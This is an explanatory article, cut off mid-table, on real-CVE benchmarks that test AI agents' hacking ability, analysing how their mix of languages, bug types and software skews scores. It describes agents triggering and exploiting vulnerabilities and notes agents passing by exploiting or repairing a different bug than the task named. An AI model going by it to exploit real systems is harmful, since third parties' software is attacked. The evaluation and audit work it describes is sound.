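# Which software and bug types real-CVE benchmarks cover, and what that means for judging AI hacking ability

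## What a real-CVE benchmark is and what its score is taken to show

A real-CVE benchmark, or real-CVE suite, is a set of tasks in which an AI agent attacks real software through known vulnerabilities. An agent is a language model that can run commands, read the results and try again. To make a task, the builders recreate the vulnerable version of a program so that it runs on demand, and write a success check, an automatic test of whether the agent completed the task. The score is the share of tasks that the agent completes. Many earlier security tests for AI used capture-the-flag exercises, which are training puzzles for security professionals that contain deliberately planted flaws.

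AI companies now publish scores on these suites when they release models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a suite named CyberGym under the heading "Cyber capability evaluations". *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the suite, notes that the system cards for the Kimi and GLM models also use it.

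Most tasks in real-CVE benchmarks involve memory bugs in open-source C and C++ libraries or flaws in PHP and Python web applications. Few involve kernels, browsers, phones, firmware or closed-source products. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from a score.

### CVE numbers and CWE labels

A CVE is a numbered public record of one vulnerability in one product. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, "CVE" alone is ambiguous because it could mean the CVE ID, which is the number, or the CVE Record, which is the description that goes with it. The program defines a vulnerability as a flaw in software, firmware, hardware or a service that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means the attacker can read something secret, change something without permission, or stop something from working.

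A CWE label names a type of mistake, and thousands of CVEs can share one label. MITRE's *New to CWE* gives the example of CWE-798, hard-coded credentials, where a programmer writes a password into the source code and administrators cannot change it. Two other types that often appear in benchmarks are among the examples in OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*. In an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787), a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. In an SQL injection (CWE-89), text that a visitor typed reaches a database as part of a command.

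The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds CWE labels, severity scores and product identifiers to CVE records. A benchmark builder can therefore look up a vulnerability's type and product fairly easily. Finding out the programming language and how the bug was discovered usually takes more research.

### From a record to a runnable task

A CVE record only describes a flaw, so benchmark builders have to give the agent vulnerable software to attack. They usually supply it in a container, which packages a program with its environment and shares the host machine's kernel, whereas a virtual machine runs its own.

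CVE-Bench (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is a University of Illinois suite of 40 web exploitation tasks. One task is built on CVE-2024-4223, a flaw in a WordPress plugin for online courses. The plugin did not check whether a visitor had permission to use some of its functions, so a stranger could add, change or delete data. The team put WordPress and the vulnerable plugin in one container and the site's database in another. The agent receives the site's address and a list of eight goals, such as reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site unresponsive. It passes if it achieves any one of them. Afterwards, a grading program checks the site for each goal, for example by recomputing a checksum of the table of posts to see whether the data changed, or by looking up the administrator's last login time.

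The suite has a "one-day" setting, in which the agent also gets the public description of the vulnerability, and a "zero-day" setting, in which it does not. The team reproduced a working attack for every task to make sure the task was solvable, which took 5 to 24 person-hours per vulnerability.

The meaning of a pass depends on how the benchmark checks for success. In a CVE-Bench task built around a flaw in a payroll system, the agent AutoGPT gained administrator access through a different, easier flaw in the login form. CVE-Bench counts this as a success because its grader checks the effect of the attack, not which flaw the agent used. Other suites require the agent to exploit the specific bug named in the task.

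### Fuzzing, OSS-Fuzz and sanitizers

Many tasks start from a bug found by fuzzing rather than from a CVE record. Fuzzing means feeding a program a very large number of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer testing an image viewer, for example, keeps producing damaged images. The viewer rejects nearly all of them, but occasionally one creates a situation its programmers never considered. Fuzzing can be slow. Wang, Shi and colleagues cite a median of 324 days for fuzzers to reveal vulnerabilities in one large set of projects. It also depends on failures that a machine can detect. A website that shows a stranger someone else's invoice keeps running normally, so a fuzzer that watches only for crashes will miss the flaw.

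OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects and stores the inputs that crash them. According to its project page, by May 2025 it had helped to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects. It supports C and C++, Rust, Go, Python, Java and JavaScript, but not closed-source projects. When the service finds a bug, it reports the crashing input to the developers and keeps checking whether they have fixed it. Once they have, a benchmark builder can use the faulty version, the repaired version and an input that crashes only the faulty one. Many of these bugs have no CVE number, but suites built from them still belong to the real-CVE family.

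Sanitizers are checks that a compiler adds to a program to expose memory errors that would otherwise be silent. They stop the program with a report when it does something like reading memory that it has already freed. The best known is LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, whose documentation lists out-of-bounds accesses, use of freed memory and double frees among the errors it detects. A program built with it typically runs at half speed and exits at the first error. False alarms are not expected, which makes the tool attractive for judging results automatically. But it is a testing tool, and LLVM warns against building its runtime into production software, so an attacker will normally face a program without it.

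### Triggering a bug and exploiting it

In CyberGym's main task, the agent receives the source code of a vulnerable program and a short description of the bug, and has to produce a proof of concept, an input that triggers the vulnerability. The benchmark runs this input on the program before and after the repair. The attempt succeeds only if a sanitizer reports a crash on the old version and none on the new one.

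One of the suite's worked examples involves a program that reads MNG files, an animated image format. One part of the file can be shorter than the program's code assumes. The agent found that code, inspected an MNG test file it came across while searching, and built a malformed image of its own. The first version had no effect. After a small change, the next one made the program read past the end of a block of memory, and the sanitizer stopped the program.

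The CyberGym task is then complete. But an attacker has gained very little, because the program only fails to open a broken picture and might not even have crashed without the sanitizer. An exploit turns the vulnerability into a security effect, such as running the attacker's code or reading protected data. This usually takes several more steps and is sometimes impossible.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests that harder part. The agent starts with an input that triggers the bug and must turn it into unauthorized code execution, which it demonstrates by retrieving a secret value it could not otherwise reach. For ordinary programs, the team had to rebuild every target without sanitizers, because a sanitizer would halt the program at the first memory error and stop any exploit there. With standard defenses switched off and a two-hour limit, the best model at the time, Claude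 Mythos Preview, succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploiting a bug into 16 separately checked capabilities, from executing the faulty line of code to taking full control. On 41 bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, the eight publicly available models in the test routinely reached the faulty code and triggered crashes, but only one ran arbitrary code, on a single bug. Mythos Preview, which was not public, did so on 18. Newer models still show a similar gap between finding bugs and exploiting them. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

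So a percentage from CyberGym and a percentage from ExploitGym measure different things, even when the underlying bugs come from the same projects.

### Four ways in which a suite can lean

Suites also differ in which vulnerabilities they contain. A suite can lean towards one programming language, one bug class (such as memory errors or SQL injection), or one software type (library, web application, kernel, browser, mobile system, firmware or closed-source product).

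These three differences usually vary together, largely because suites also differ in how their bugs were first found. A suite that draws on fuzzing with sanitizers will mostly contain memory errors, because sanitizers detect those. Memory errors occur mainly in C and C++, and libraries that read files are convenient to fuzz, so the choice of where to look for bugs determines most of the suite's composition.

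How a bug was found can matter even when the other three stay fixed. ExploitGym's browser tasks all concern V8, but Google's fuzzers found some of the bugs and people reported others. Agents had relatively more success with the human-reported ones. Wang, Schiller and colleagues suggest that people tend to report bugs with a clear and serious effect, whereas many fuzzer crashes are shallow or hard to exploit. This explanation is plausible, though they did not test it separately. If it is right, a low exploitation score on fuzzer-found bugs may partly reflect bugs that nobody could exploit.

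### Declared scope and the wider claim

A benchmark can be narrow and still be sound. CyberGym is explicitly limited to memory-safety vulnerabilities that sanitizers can detect in widely distributed C and C++ projects. Wang, Shi and colleagues defend this choice because such bugs make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and because the tools for checking them are reliable. They also acknowledge that this focus may miss much of the wider range of vulnerabilities. The CVE-Bench paper similarly states that its benchmark covers 40 web vulnerabilities from a particular range of dates and cannot detect an attack outside its eight goals.

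Problems arise when people treat a score on a narrow suite as a measure of hacking ability in general. The CyberGym paper does this when it calls the suite "a reliable proxy for agents' real-world cybersecurity capabilities". To support the claim, it had two models search for new bugs in 431 projects. GPT-5, which had done better on the benchmark, found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and GPT-4.1 found 7. This is useful evidence because the bugs were new and nobody had selected them for the test, but the experiment covered only two models and only projects that OSS-Fuzz supports. It suggests that models that are better at reproducing old bugs in fuzzed open-source software are also better at finding new ones in the same kind of software. It did not test whether they are also better at attacking a phone or a company's web portal.

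Companies' summaries can invite a similar reading. Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the "strongest overall cyber capabilities" of any model it had released, and named ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym among the evaluations on which Mythos 5.1 beat an earlier model. The claim is fairly modest because it compares only Anthropic's own models, and the company has other evidence besides these four evaluations. But none of the four uses web applications as targets, so they can't support the word "overall" without a further argument that the advantage carries over to other kinds of software.

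Models also score close to the maximum on some suites, which hides differences of another kind. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* discusses why people disagreed about Mythos Preview and points out that many of the benchmarks first used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, although the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

### The target population

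Earlier work from Daniel Kang's laboratory had shown agents exploiting web vulnerabilities. In a short talk, also titled *CVE-Bench*, Kang, one of the benchmark's creators, asked, "can AI actually find 60% of all vulnerabilities in the wild?" The answer depends on whether the tested vulnerabilities represent the rest. Kang's team tried to avoid sampling bias by taking critical-severity, open-source cases from a fixed range of dates. This prevents hand-picking, but because of the filters, the sample at best represents critical flaws that the team could reproduce in open-source web applications.

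The target population is the full set of vulnerabilities someone wants to draw a conclusion about. It might be every CVE published in a year, every flaw in the software a hospital runs, or only the memory bugs in fuzzed C libraries. A score can be good evidence about one target population and poor evidence about another.

An invented example shows how much the mix of tasks can matter. Suppose there are only two categories of vulnerability, memory bugs in libraries and flaws in web applications. Agent A solves 80% of the library tasks and 20% of the web tasks, while Agent B solves 50% of each.

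| | Library tasks solved | Web tasks solved | Score on a suite of 90 library and 10 web tasks | Score on a suite of 10 library and 90 web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 20% | 74% | 26% |
| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Agent A has the same skills in both columns. Its score falls from 74% to 26%, and the two agents swap ranks, only because the builders chose different tasks.

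The score is the weighted average *w* × (library success rate) + (1 − *w*) × (web success rate), where *w* is the share of library tasks. Suppose the target population is 30% library bugs and 70% web flaws. Agent A would solve 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% of it, so the library-heavy suite overstates the agent's success rate by 36 percentage points. This error is the difference between the suite's and the population's shares of library bugs (0.9 − 0.3) multiplied by the difference between the agent's two success rates (80% − 20%). The error is zero if the suite has the same mix as the population, or if the agent is equally good at both categories, as Agent B is.

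Anyone who knows the two success rates and the population's mix can correct the score by weighting the rates to match that mix. If the suite had 100 library tasks and no web tasks, Agent A would score 80%, but this correction would be impossible because there would be no web success rate.

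## How to count what a suite contains

A suite's score depends on its mix of tasks, so anyone using the score needs to know the mix. Builders usually publish the number of tasks and projects and one or two breakdowns, often by severity or crash type. An audit of the task list can supply the rest. The auditor decides what counts as one item, then labels every item by language, weakness, software type and how the bug was found. From these labels, the auditor can calculate each category's share and how concentrated the suite is, and list the empty categories.

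### Choosing the unit

The count should start from the full task list of a named version, because summaries contain errors and suites change. CVE-Bench has 40 tasks, but the counts in Zhu and colleagues' summary of severity scores add up to 39. The full list has two CVEs that score above 9.8 out of 10, in the programs Genie and SuiteCRM, and the summary counts only one of them.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested one group of models on 615 tasks and a later group on an enlarged suite of 920. A percentage from that benchmark means little unless the reader knows which set of tasks it refers to. The count should also exclude candidates that the builders dropped. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, started with 48 vulnerabilities in the PHP interpreter and kept 2.

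The vulnerability is usually the best unit to count. SEC-bench has two tasks for each of its 200 vulnerabilities. In one, the agent writes a proof of concept, and in the other it repairs the program. Counting tasks would therefore double the total without adding any software.

Projects are harder to count. Wang and colleagues report 31 projects in BountyBench, a 40-task suite based on bug bounties, while Shi and colleagues report 25. CVE-Bench has 26 projects if WordPress and its plugins count as one, but it could have as many as 36 if each of its 11 WordPress tasks involves a different plugin. Either way of counting WordPress plugins is defensible, so the auditor has to pick a rule and state it. Plugins have different authors and code, but an agent that knows how WordPress handles logins and permissions can use that knowledge against all of them.

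Suites also overlap. CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E have 2,427 entries in total but fewer distinct bugs, because CyberGym-E2E takes part of its data from CyberGym. SEC-bench started from CVE records rather than OSS-Fuzz reports, but 24 of its 29 projects also appear in CyberGym (counting its "libjpeg" as libjpeg-turbo). Those 24 projects supply 194 of its 200 vulnerabilities, although the individual bugs may differ from CyberGym's.

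### Labelling each vulnerability

The language label should describe the code that contained the fault. The fix is the most reliable evidence of where that code is, because it shows which file the developers had to change.

Suites built from CVE records can classify weaknesses by CWE label, and suites built from fuzzing can classify them by crash type, the short description a sanitizer prints when it stops a program. A CWE label is supposed to name the mistake, whereas a crash type names the first symptom. If a program miscalculates a length and then reads too far, the sanitizer reports the read. Wang and colleagues warn that their crash types may not fully reflect the underlying causes, so an auditor should keep the two kinds of label in separate columns.

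The software-type label should describe the program that receives the attacker's input when the task runs. In most suites, a fuzzer or a person found the bugs, but *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) uses only bugs that an AI analyser found. Public records often omit how a bug was found, in which case "unknown" is a better entry than a guess.

Some of these labels need judgement, so two people should assign them separately and compare results. Wang and colleagues did this when they checked whether CyberGym's bug descriptions were good enough to work from. Two of them reviewed 300 examples independently, then settled their disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

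### Hard cases

"PHP" can refer to code written in PHP, such as a WordPress plugin, or to the interpreter that runs PHP code, which is written in C. CyberGym's 22 PHP bugs are in the interpreter. An agent may attack the interpreter by giving it a PHP script, but to find the right script it has to understand how the C code manages memory. These bugs therefore belong under C, with "language interpreter" as the software type, as do CyberGym's three bugs in the main Python interpreter. Adding the 22 to CVE-Bench's PHP tasks would mix bugs in C code with bugs in PHP code.

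When a package mixes languages, the right label is the language of the code that contains the flaw. One CVE-Bench task concerns llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs run language models through a C++ library. The flaw is in the Python code that fills in chat templates, so the label is Python. If it were an overflow in the compiled library, the label would be C++, even though the user installed a Python package. If a repair changes files in both languages, the auditor can record both and count half a vulnerability toward each.

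Programming language is also a poor guide to the type of weakness. Zabbix, a monitoring system in CVE-Bench, has a PHP website and a C server. Its task involves an SQL injection in the server, so the task counts as C even though the bug is not a memory error.

Project names can also mislead about software type. CyberGym has no tests of operating-system kernels, though someone labelling by name might put the share at about 3%. The suite contains 29 bugs from SerenityOS, an operating system, and 18 from SELinux, a security system for Linux, but OSS-Fuzz runs code from these projects as ordinary programs, outside any kernel. Wang and colleagues mention operating systems among the suite's application domains and give QEMU as the example, but QEMU is an emulator and supplies one bug.

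### A full count of CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues list the application behind each of their 40 CVEs, but not the language it is written in. The table below adds the language, as a first count based on general knowledge of each project. An auditor would still have to confirm each label in the repository, at the vulnerable version.

| Language | Tasks | Share | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 24 | 60% | WordPress or its plugins (11), Cacti (2), Dolibarr (2), Froxlor, PrestaShop, Lylme Spage, stock, SeaCMS, Online Medicine Ordering, SuiteCRM, Billing System, Payroll System |
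| Python | 8 | 20% | LoLLMs (3), llama-cpp-python, Lightning AI, ChuanhuChatGPT, D-Tale, Ebookmeta |
| Rust | 3 | 7.5% | PWAsForFirefox, Spin, Stalwart |
| TypeScript | 2 | 5% | Lobe Chat, Jan |
| C | 2 | 5% | Zabbix, Fluent Bit |
| Java | 1 | 2.5% | Genie |

Six languages sounds varied, but PHP and Python account for 80% of the tasks. A single number can express this. Square each language's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total:

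effective number = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²)

Here *p*₁ is the share of the first category, *p*₂ the share of the second, and so on for all *k* categories. The sum in the denominator is the probability that two tasks drawn at random with replacement fall in the same category, such as the same language. Economists use the same sum to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. If all the shares are equal, the effective number is the number of categories. If one category has nearly everything, it is close to 1.

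For CVE-Bench, the squared language shares are 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.0056 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.0006, which sum to about 0.411. The effective number of languages is 1/0.411, or about 2.4, so the suite is about as varied as one divided evenly between two or three languages. The doubtful labels don't change the result much. Counting Zabbix as PHP would lower it to 2.3.

Some categories are also too small to give a reliable success rate of their own. An agent can score only 0% or 100% on Java, and one more success in Python raises its score there by 12.5 percentage points.

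The suite looks more varied by application type. Zhu and colleagues sort it into ten types, the largest being content management with 12 tasks, AI or machine learning with 7, and business management with 6. Their "web applications" also include a mail server, a tool that collects logs, and a Python library that reads e-book files. But the suite has no kernels, phone systems, firmware, closed-source products or browser engines (PWAsForFirefox is an add-on with a companion program). Most of these gaps follow from the suite's declared scope, but an auditor should still list them as rows with a zero, because readers of a chart of ten application types will not notice what is missing.

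CVE-Bench's task list also records which of the eight attack goals the team achieved when it reproduced each vulnerability. Reading a database and creating a file on the server are the most common, with nine tasks each, followed by making the site unresponsive with seven and gaining extra privileges with six. The effective number of goals is 5.9, much higher than the effective number of languages. But goal and language are closely linked. All nine database-reading tasks are in PHP applications, while none of the file-creation tasks are. All eight Python tasks involve creating or reading files. If an agent does well at reading databases and badly at creating files, we can't tell from CVE-Bench whether the goal or the language made the difference.

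### Concentration by project

The same formula works for projects. These figures come from the four teams' published project lists, counting WordPress and its plugins as one project.

| Suite | Vulnerabilities | Projects | Share from the five largest projects | Effective number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 40 | 26 | 48% | 10 |
| SEC-bench | 200 | 29 | 66% | 9 |
| CyberGym-E2E | 920 | 139 | 36% | 28 |
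| CyberGym | 1,507 | 188 | 25% | 46 |

SEC-bench has five times as many vulnerabilities as CVE-Bench but slightly less variety by this measure. Five projects supply 132 of its 200 vulnerabilities: the multimedia toolkit gpac (43), the image processor ImageMagick (31), the small Ruby interpreter mruby (21), the CAD file library LibreDWG (20) and the JavaScript engine njs (17). An agent that understands gpac's file formats has an advantage on more than a fifth of the suite.

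CVE-Bench's effective number of projects depends heavily on how WordPress plugins are counted. If all 11 WordPress tasks involve different plugins and each plugin counts as a project, the effective number rises from 10 to 32. This change is much larger than the one from relabelling a language, so an audit should report both numbers.

CyberGym is the broadest of the four, but its bugs are spread unevenly across projects. Of its 188 projects, 51 supply one bug each, while the program-building toolkit GNU Binutils supplies 103 and the document interpreter Ghostscript supplies 88. Wang and colleagues resampled the tasks to weight projects and crash types more evenly, and their conclusions about the models stayed the same. This is good evidence that the rankings don't depend on Binutils and Ghostscript. But resampling can't add software that the suite lacks, and CyberGym is very uniform in other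 respects.

### Crash types in CyberGym

All but three of CyberGym's 1,507 bugs are in projects that Wang and colleagues label as C or C++. Two of the others are in a Rust project and one is in a Swift project. If C and C++ count as one language, the effective number of languages is 1.0. Counting them separately would raise it to about 1.4, but that split would be unreliable because the published list labels curl, FFmpeg and OpenSSL as C++, although all three are mainly in C.

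The suite has 28 crash types. The most common, with 458 bugs (30.4%), is a read past the end of a block of heap memory, which is memory that programs request as they run. Uses of memory that the program never set to a value are second, with 287 (19.0%), and reads from an address that belongs to no known block are third, with 163 (10.8%). These three types make up 60% of the suite, and the effective number of crash types is 6.3.

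Even this overstates the variety, because sanitizers separate bugs that a CWE label would group together. They report reads past the end of heap, stack and global buffers as three crash types, but all three are out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125). Together they make up 38% of the suite.

Grouping the crash types into reads and writes is more useful for judging attacks. The sanitizer stops the program at an invalid read in 882 of the bugs (59%) and at an invalid write in only 218 (14%). The labels of the remaining 407 do not specify either. An invalid write is generally more useful to an attacker because it can change the program's data, whereas an invalid read may only leak some memory or crash the program. These counts are a rough guide at best, because a program that reads out of bounds might go on to write out of bounds if the sanitizer did not stop it.

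SEC-bench uses CWE labels but has a similar mix. Lee and colleagues report that out-of-bounds reads and writes are the most frequent bugs. They also found many uses of freed memory and null-pointer dereferences, in which a program follows an address that was never filled in. All the projects are in C or C++. SEC-bench includes only bugs that a sanitizer could confirm, so starting from CVE records did little to broaden the range of weaknesses.

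### Many weakness types in eight programs

HoF-Bench covers 39 CWE types but only eight repositories. It contains 95 CVEs that the security company AISLE credits to its own AI analyser. The most common types are cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a website to run a script in another visitor's browser (9 cases), SQL injection (8), incorrect authorization (8), improper access control (7) and null-pointer dereference (6). OpenSSL, curl, GnuTLS and Apache httpd are infrastructure software in C, and pearweb, FOGProject, OpenEMR and WeKan are web applications in PHP or JavaScript.

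The CWE count is also somewhat inflated. The catalogue is a hierarchy, and "improper access control" is a broad heading that includes "incorrect authorization". Two people could label the same flaw differently because one was more specific.

HoF-Bench's CVEs are split fairly evenly among three languages, with 45 in C, 26 in PHP and 24 in JavaScript. CVE-Bench covers six languages, but two of them account for most of its CVEs and the other four have very few. HoF-Bench therefore has a higher effective number of languages, 2.8 compared with 2.4, and is more useful for comparing languages.

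Simecek and colleagues made that comparison for bug detection. They gave an analyser between one and seven source files, always including the one with the main flaw, and asked it to report vulnerabilities. An AI judge counted a report as correct only if it identified the same code path, cause, attack condition and impact as the CVE. The team ran ten small or inexpensive models four times each, with and without a generated summary of the program's security context. The best model found 65 of the 95 in its four runs.

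Results differed greatly by language. With the added context, the median model found 81% of the JavaScript CVEs, 63% of those in PHP and 31% of those in C. Memory bugs occur mainly in C and SQL injection in PHP, so Simecek and colleagues also compared the languages on 37 authorization and authentication flaws, the only broad class present in all three. On average, 8.1 of the ten models found a given flaw of this class in JavaScript, 5.8 in PHP and 3.0 in C. In a regression, language explained more than twice as much of the variation as vulnerability class did.

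So a chart of CWE types would have hidden the difference that mattered most, which was between languages. But with only eight programs, the data cannot separate language from the size and design of the particular projects. WeKan appears to be the only JavaScript repository of the eight, so the JavaScript result may be a result about WeKan. Larger source files were also harder, even within C. Simecek and colleagues suggest, in what they call speculation, that in the web applications the evidence for a flaw is usually visible in the files the model receives, while in C it depends on what happened across many earlier function calls.

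HoF-Bench is also limited to bugs that AISLE's analyser had already found, so it contains none that the analyser missed. All its authors worked for or with AISLE, and they advise readers to treat it as a vendor-built benchmark. They released the data and raw results so that others can check their choices.

### Exploitation, detection and repair

An audit of contents also has to record what the agent must do, because the same vulnerabilities can be used to test different tasks. PatchEval was designed to test repairs, but *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether an agent could write a working proof of concept. The paper tested its agent on 230 vulnerabilities from PatchEval, in Go, JavaScript and Python, and 387 from SecBench.js, which covers packages from the JavaScript registry npm. The table gives these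 numbers, which may not cover all of either collection.

The other addition is *CyberBench* (2026), a leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. It uses more recent OSS-Fuzz bugs than CyberGym does.

| Suite | Vulnerabilities | Languages | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 40 | PHP 60%, Python 20%, four others | Exploits a running application |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | C and C++, except 3 | Triggers a described bug |
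| SEC-bench | 200 | C and C++ | Triggers a described bug; separately, repairs it |
| CyberGym-E2E | 920 | C and C++, except 1 | Finds, triggers and repairs a bug |
| CyberBench v1.1 | 60 to trigger, 56 to repair | Mostly native code such as C and C++ | Finds and triggers a bug; separately, repairs one |
| HoF-Bench | 95 | C 47%, PHP 27%, JavaScript 25% | Detects and explains a flaw |
| SecBench.js | 387 | JavaScript | Reproduces a described flaw |
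| PatchEval | 230 | Go, JavaScript, Python | Repairs a flaw, or reproduces it in Liu and colleagues' test |

Only CVE-Bench tests exploitation of a running application. The suites with the most bugs test only triggering a fault, or triggering and then repairing it.

CyberBench shows why the last column belongs next to any score. Its headline number combines an offensive skill with a defensive one. Vals AI also counts a model's refusal to attempt a task as a failure, so a low score can mean caution as well as inability. The benchmark's name doesn't indicate what its tasks cover. Vals AI points out that most of them involve memory or similar faults in native code, and that they do not cover areas such as web application security or network intrusion.

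A model's score can change a great deal with the task, even when the software stays the same. On CyberGym-E2E's 920 bugs, GPT-5.4 repaired 87.1% when it received the crashing input and the crash report, but succeeded on 65.9% when it had to find, trigger and repair a bug by itself.

That second figure also shows a limit of labelling. In the full task, the agent passes if it finds and repairs any bug that makes a sanitizer stop the program, and many projects contain more than one. Shi and colleagues checked whether each repair also stopped the crash from the original bug. GPT-5.4's repairs did so in only 22.2% of tasks, so about two thirds of its successes apparently involved a different bug from the one in the task list. To break this score down by weakness, an auditor would have to label the crashes that the agents produced.

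## Why fuzzed C and C++ libraries supply so many tasks

CyberGym, CyberGym-E2E and SEC-bench consist almost entirely of bugs in C and C++ code, mainly because such bugs are easier to turn into benchmark tasks. OSS-Fuzz already stores most of what a task needs for thousands of them, and a sanitizer can check the result without anyone writing a test for each program.

### One bug from crash to task

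To join OSS-Fuzz, a project's developers need a public repository, a build recipe and at least one fuzz target, which is a small program that passes the fuzzer's input to part of the project's code. When an input causes a crash, the service files a report with the type of crash and an estimate of its severity. It then retests the input, usually once a day, until it no longer causes a crash.

*ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) follows a bug in ImageMagick through this process. OSS-Fuzz found the crash, the maintainers fixed the bug the next day, and OSS-Fuzz confirmed that the input no longer caused the crash. But the commit (a saved set of changes) that OSS-Fuzz recorded as the fix only updated the change log. The actual fix was somewhere among 14 commits that changed 83 files.

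A benchmark builder needs the exact commit that fixed the bug, because the success check compares the program just before and just after the fix. The builder also has to compile both versions, possibly years later. ImageMagick, for example, relies on 15 separate components, and their current versions often don't work with an old version of ImageMagick. OSS-Fuzz's reproduction tool restores the old version of the main project but uses current versions of the other components.

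ARVO consists of a dataset and the software that produces it, and is designed to solve both problems. The software restores each component to a version from the right date, replaces dead download links and rebuilds the program. It then runs the stored input and rejects the bug unless the old version crashes and the repaired one does not. To find the repair, it tests a commit in the middle of the range, discards the half that cannot contain the repair, and repeats. Searching fourteen commits takes about four rounds. The software produces two containers, one vulnerable and one repaired, that a researcher can start with a single command.

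ARVO reproduced 81 of 100 randomly chosen OSS-Fuzz bugs, while OSS-Fuzz's older tool reproduced 37. The gap was widest for complex programs with five or more components, where ARVO reproduced 21 of 24 bugs and the older tool reproduced none. ARVO therefore increased the supply of tasks and made it less biased towards simple programs.

OSS-Fuzz is the obvious place to look for a thousand tasks. Mei and colleagues started from 8,921 reports that it had labelled as security-related, reproducible and fixed. At publication they had 6,138 working vulnerabilities from 311 projects and had not finished trying the rest. Their latest full rebuild took about four weeks on one large server, and maintenance takes a few hours of human work per season. They contrast this with an earlier project in which people spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 reported vulnerabilities, nearly ten hours each.

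Mei and colleagues found errors in about 14.5% of the 10,440 records they examined, including more than 300 bugs that OSS-Fuzz considered fixed but that still crashed the newest version. For one bug in the image library libheif, OSS-Fuzz identified an edit to a README file as the fix, but the real repair came almost two years later. ARVO corrects many of these errors, but Mei and colleagues estimate that about one in ten of the repairs it identifies is still wrong. Usually the change stops the input from causing a crash, for example by altering the fuzz target, but leaves the vulnerability in place.

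### What CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E add

CyberGym adapts 1,368 tasks from ARVO, covering bugs up to July 2024, and adds 139 newer ones from OSS-Fuzz. The table shows that these sources already had most of what the benchmark needed.

| Part of a task | Already in OSS-Fuzz | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable program | Source code and build recipe | Matching old components (ARVO) |
| Known solution | Crashing input | Nothing |
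| Success check | Sanitizer and retest after the fix | Exact repair commit (ARVO, or CyberGym for newer bugs) |
| Description for the agent | No ready-made description | Summary of the developers' commit message (CyberGym) |

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the descriptions by rephrasing the developers' commit message for each fix. The median description is 24 words long. They dropped bugs whose commit message gave too little information about the flaw or covered several fixes. They also reran every crashing input and removed near-duplicates, which are common in this kind of data. In ARVO, 1,550 of the 6,138 entries are duplicates, mostly because one fix resolved several crashes.

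Filtering by commit message favours projects whose developers explain their changes, though bugs in projects with terse commit messages may be just as serious.

CyberGym-E2E also asks agents to repair the bug, so it needs tests that show whether the repaired program still works. Shi and colleagues had about 1,400 candidates after discarding those with unclear or mixed commit messages, and about 1,200 after rebuilding the programs. An AI agent then tried to build and run each project's own tests, which left about 800. Human experts accepted 74% of these, giving the suite its first 615 tasks. This process favours well-tested projects. Every stage only removes bugs from the OSS-Fuzz set, so the process could not have added bugs in web applications or phones.

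### Why a sanitizer is a convenient judge

CyberGym uses the same before-and-after sanitizer check for all 188 of its projects, so it doesn't need separate definitions of a successful attack for a font library and a video decoder. SEC-bench starts from CVE records but also uses sanitizer reports as its standard. This let Lee and colleagues leave most of the verification to AI agents, at an average cost of $0.87 per vulnerability, followed by manual inspection. CVE-Bench, by contrast, took hours of human work per vulnerability.

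The rule can be this general because certain memory operations, such as reading memory the program has already freed, are wrong in any program. Authorization, however, depends on local rules, such as a hospital's rules about which nurses may open a particular patient's file. Software that shows the file to the wrong nurse runs exactly as it would for the right one. A cryptographic library that accepts a forged signature also runs normally. To detect either flaw automatically, someone has to write a check that specifies what the program should have done.

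CyberGym's tasks for OpenSSL, a cryptography library, therefore involve faults that a sanitizer can catch, not cryptographic weaknesses. Mei and colleagues say that ARVO excludes logic flaws because they don't cause a crash. ARVO also misses many race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the timing of events, because the same input may crash the program on one run and not on the next.

Automatic checks can detect more than memory errors. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report on an automated system for finding and repairing bugs, describes how OSS-Fuzz tests Java programs with Jazzer, a fuzzer that has its own sanitizers for flaws such as command injection, where an attacker's text runs as a system command, and path traversal, where it leads the program to a file outside the intended folder. The ATLANTIS team's test set has 152 Java vulnerabilities and 130 in C and C++. The team could choose that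 balance because people had inserted the vulnerabilities into the code, whereas a real-CVE suite is limited to bugs that already exist.

### The supply in memory-safe languages

OSS-Fuzz also tests programs in languages that prevent most memory errors, such as Java, Go, Python and Rust. It covered 1,311 projects in September 2025. In *Does Programming Language Matter?*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026) took the projects with at least ten resolved bugs and grouped them by main language, leaving out JavaScript and Swift because they had only two such projects each.

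| Main language | Projects | Bugs found by fuzzing | Share of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 264 | 47,128 | 76.7% |
| C | 78 | 5,364 | 8.7% |
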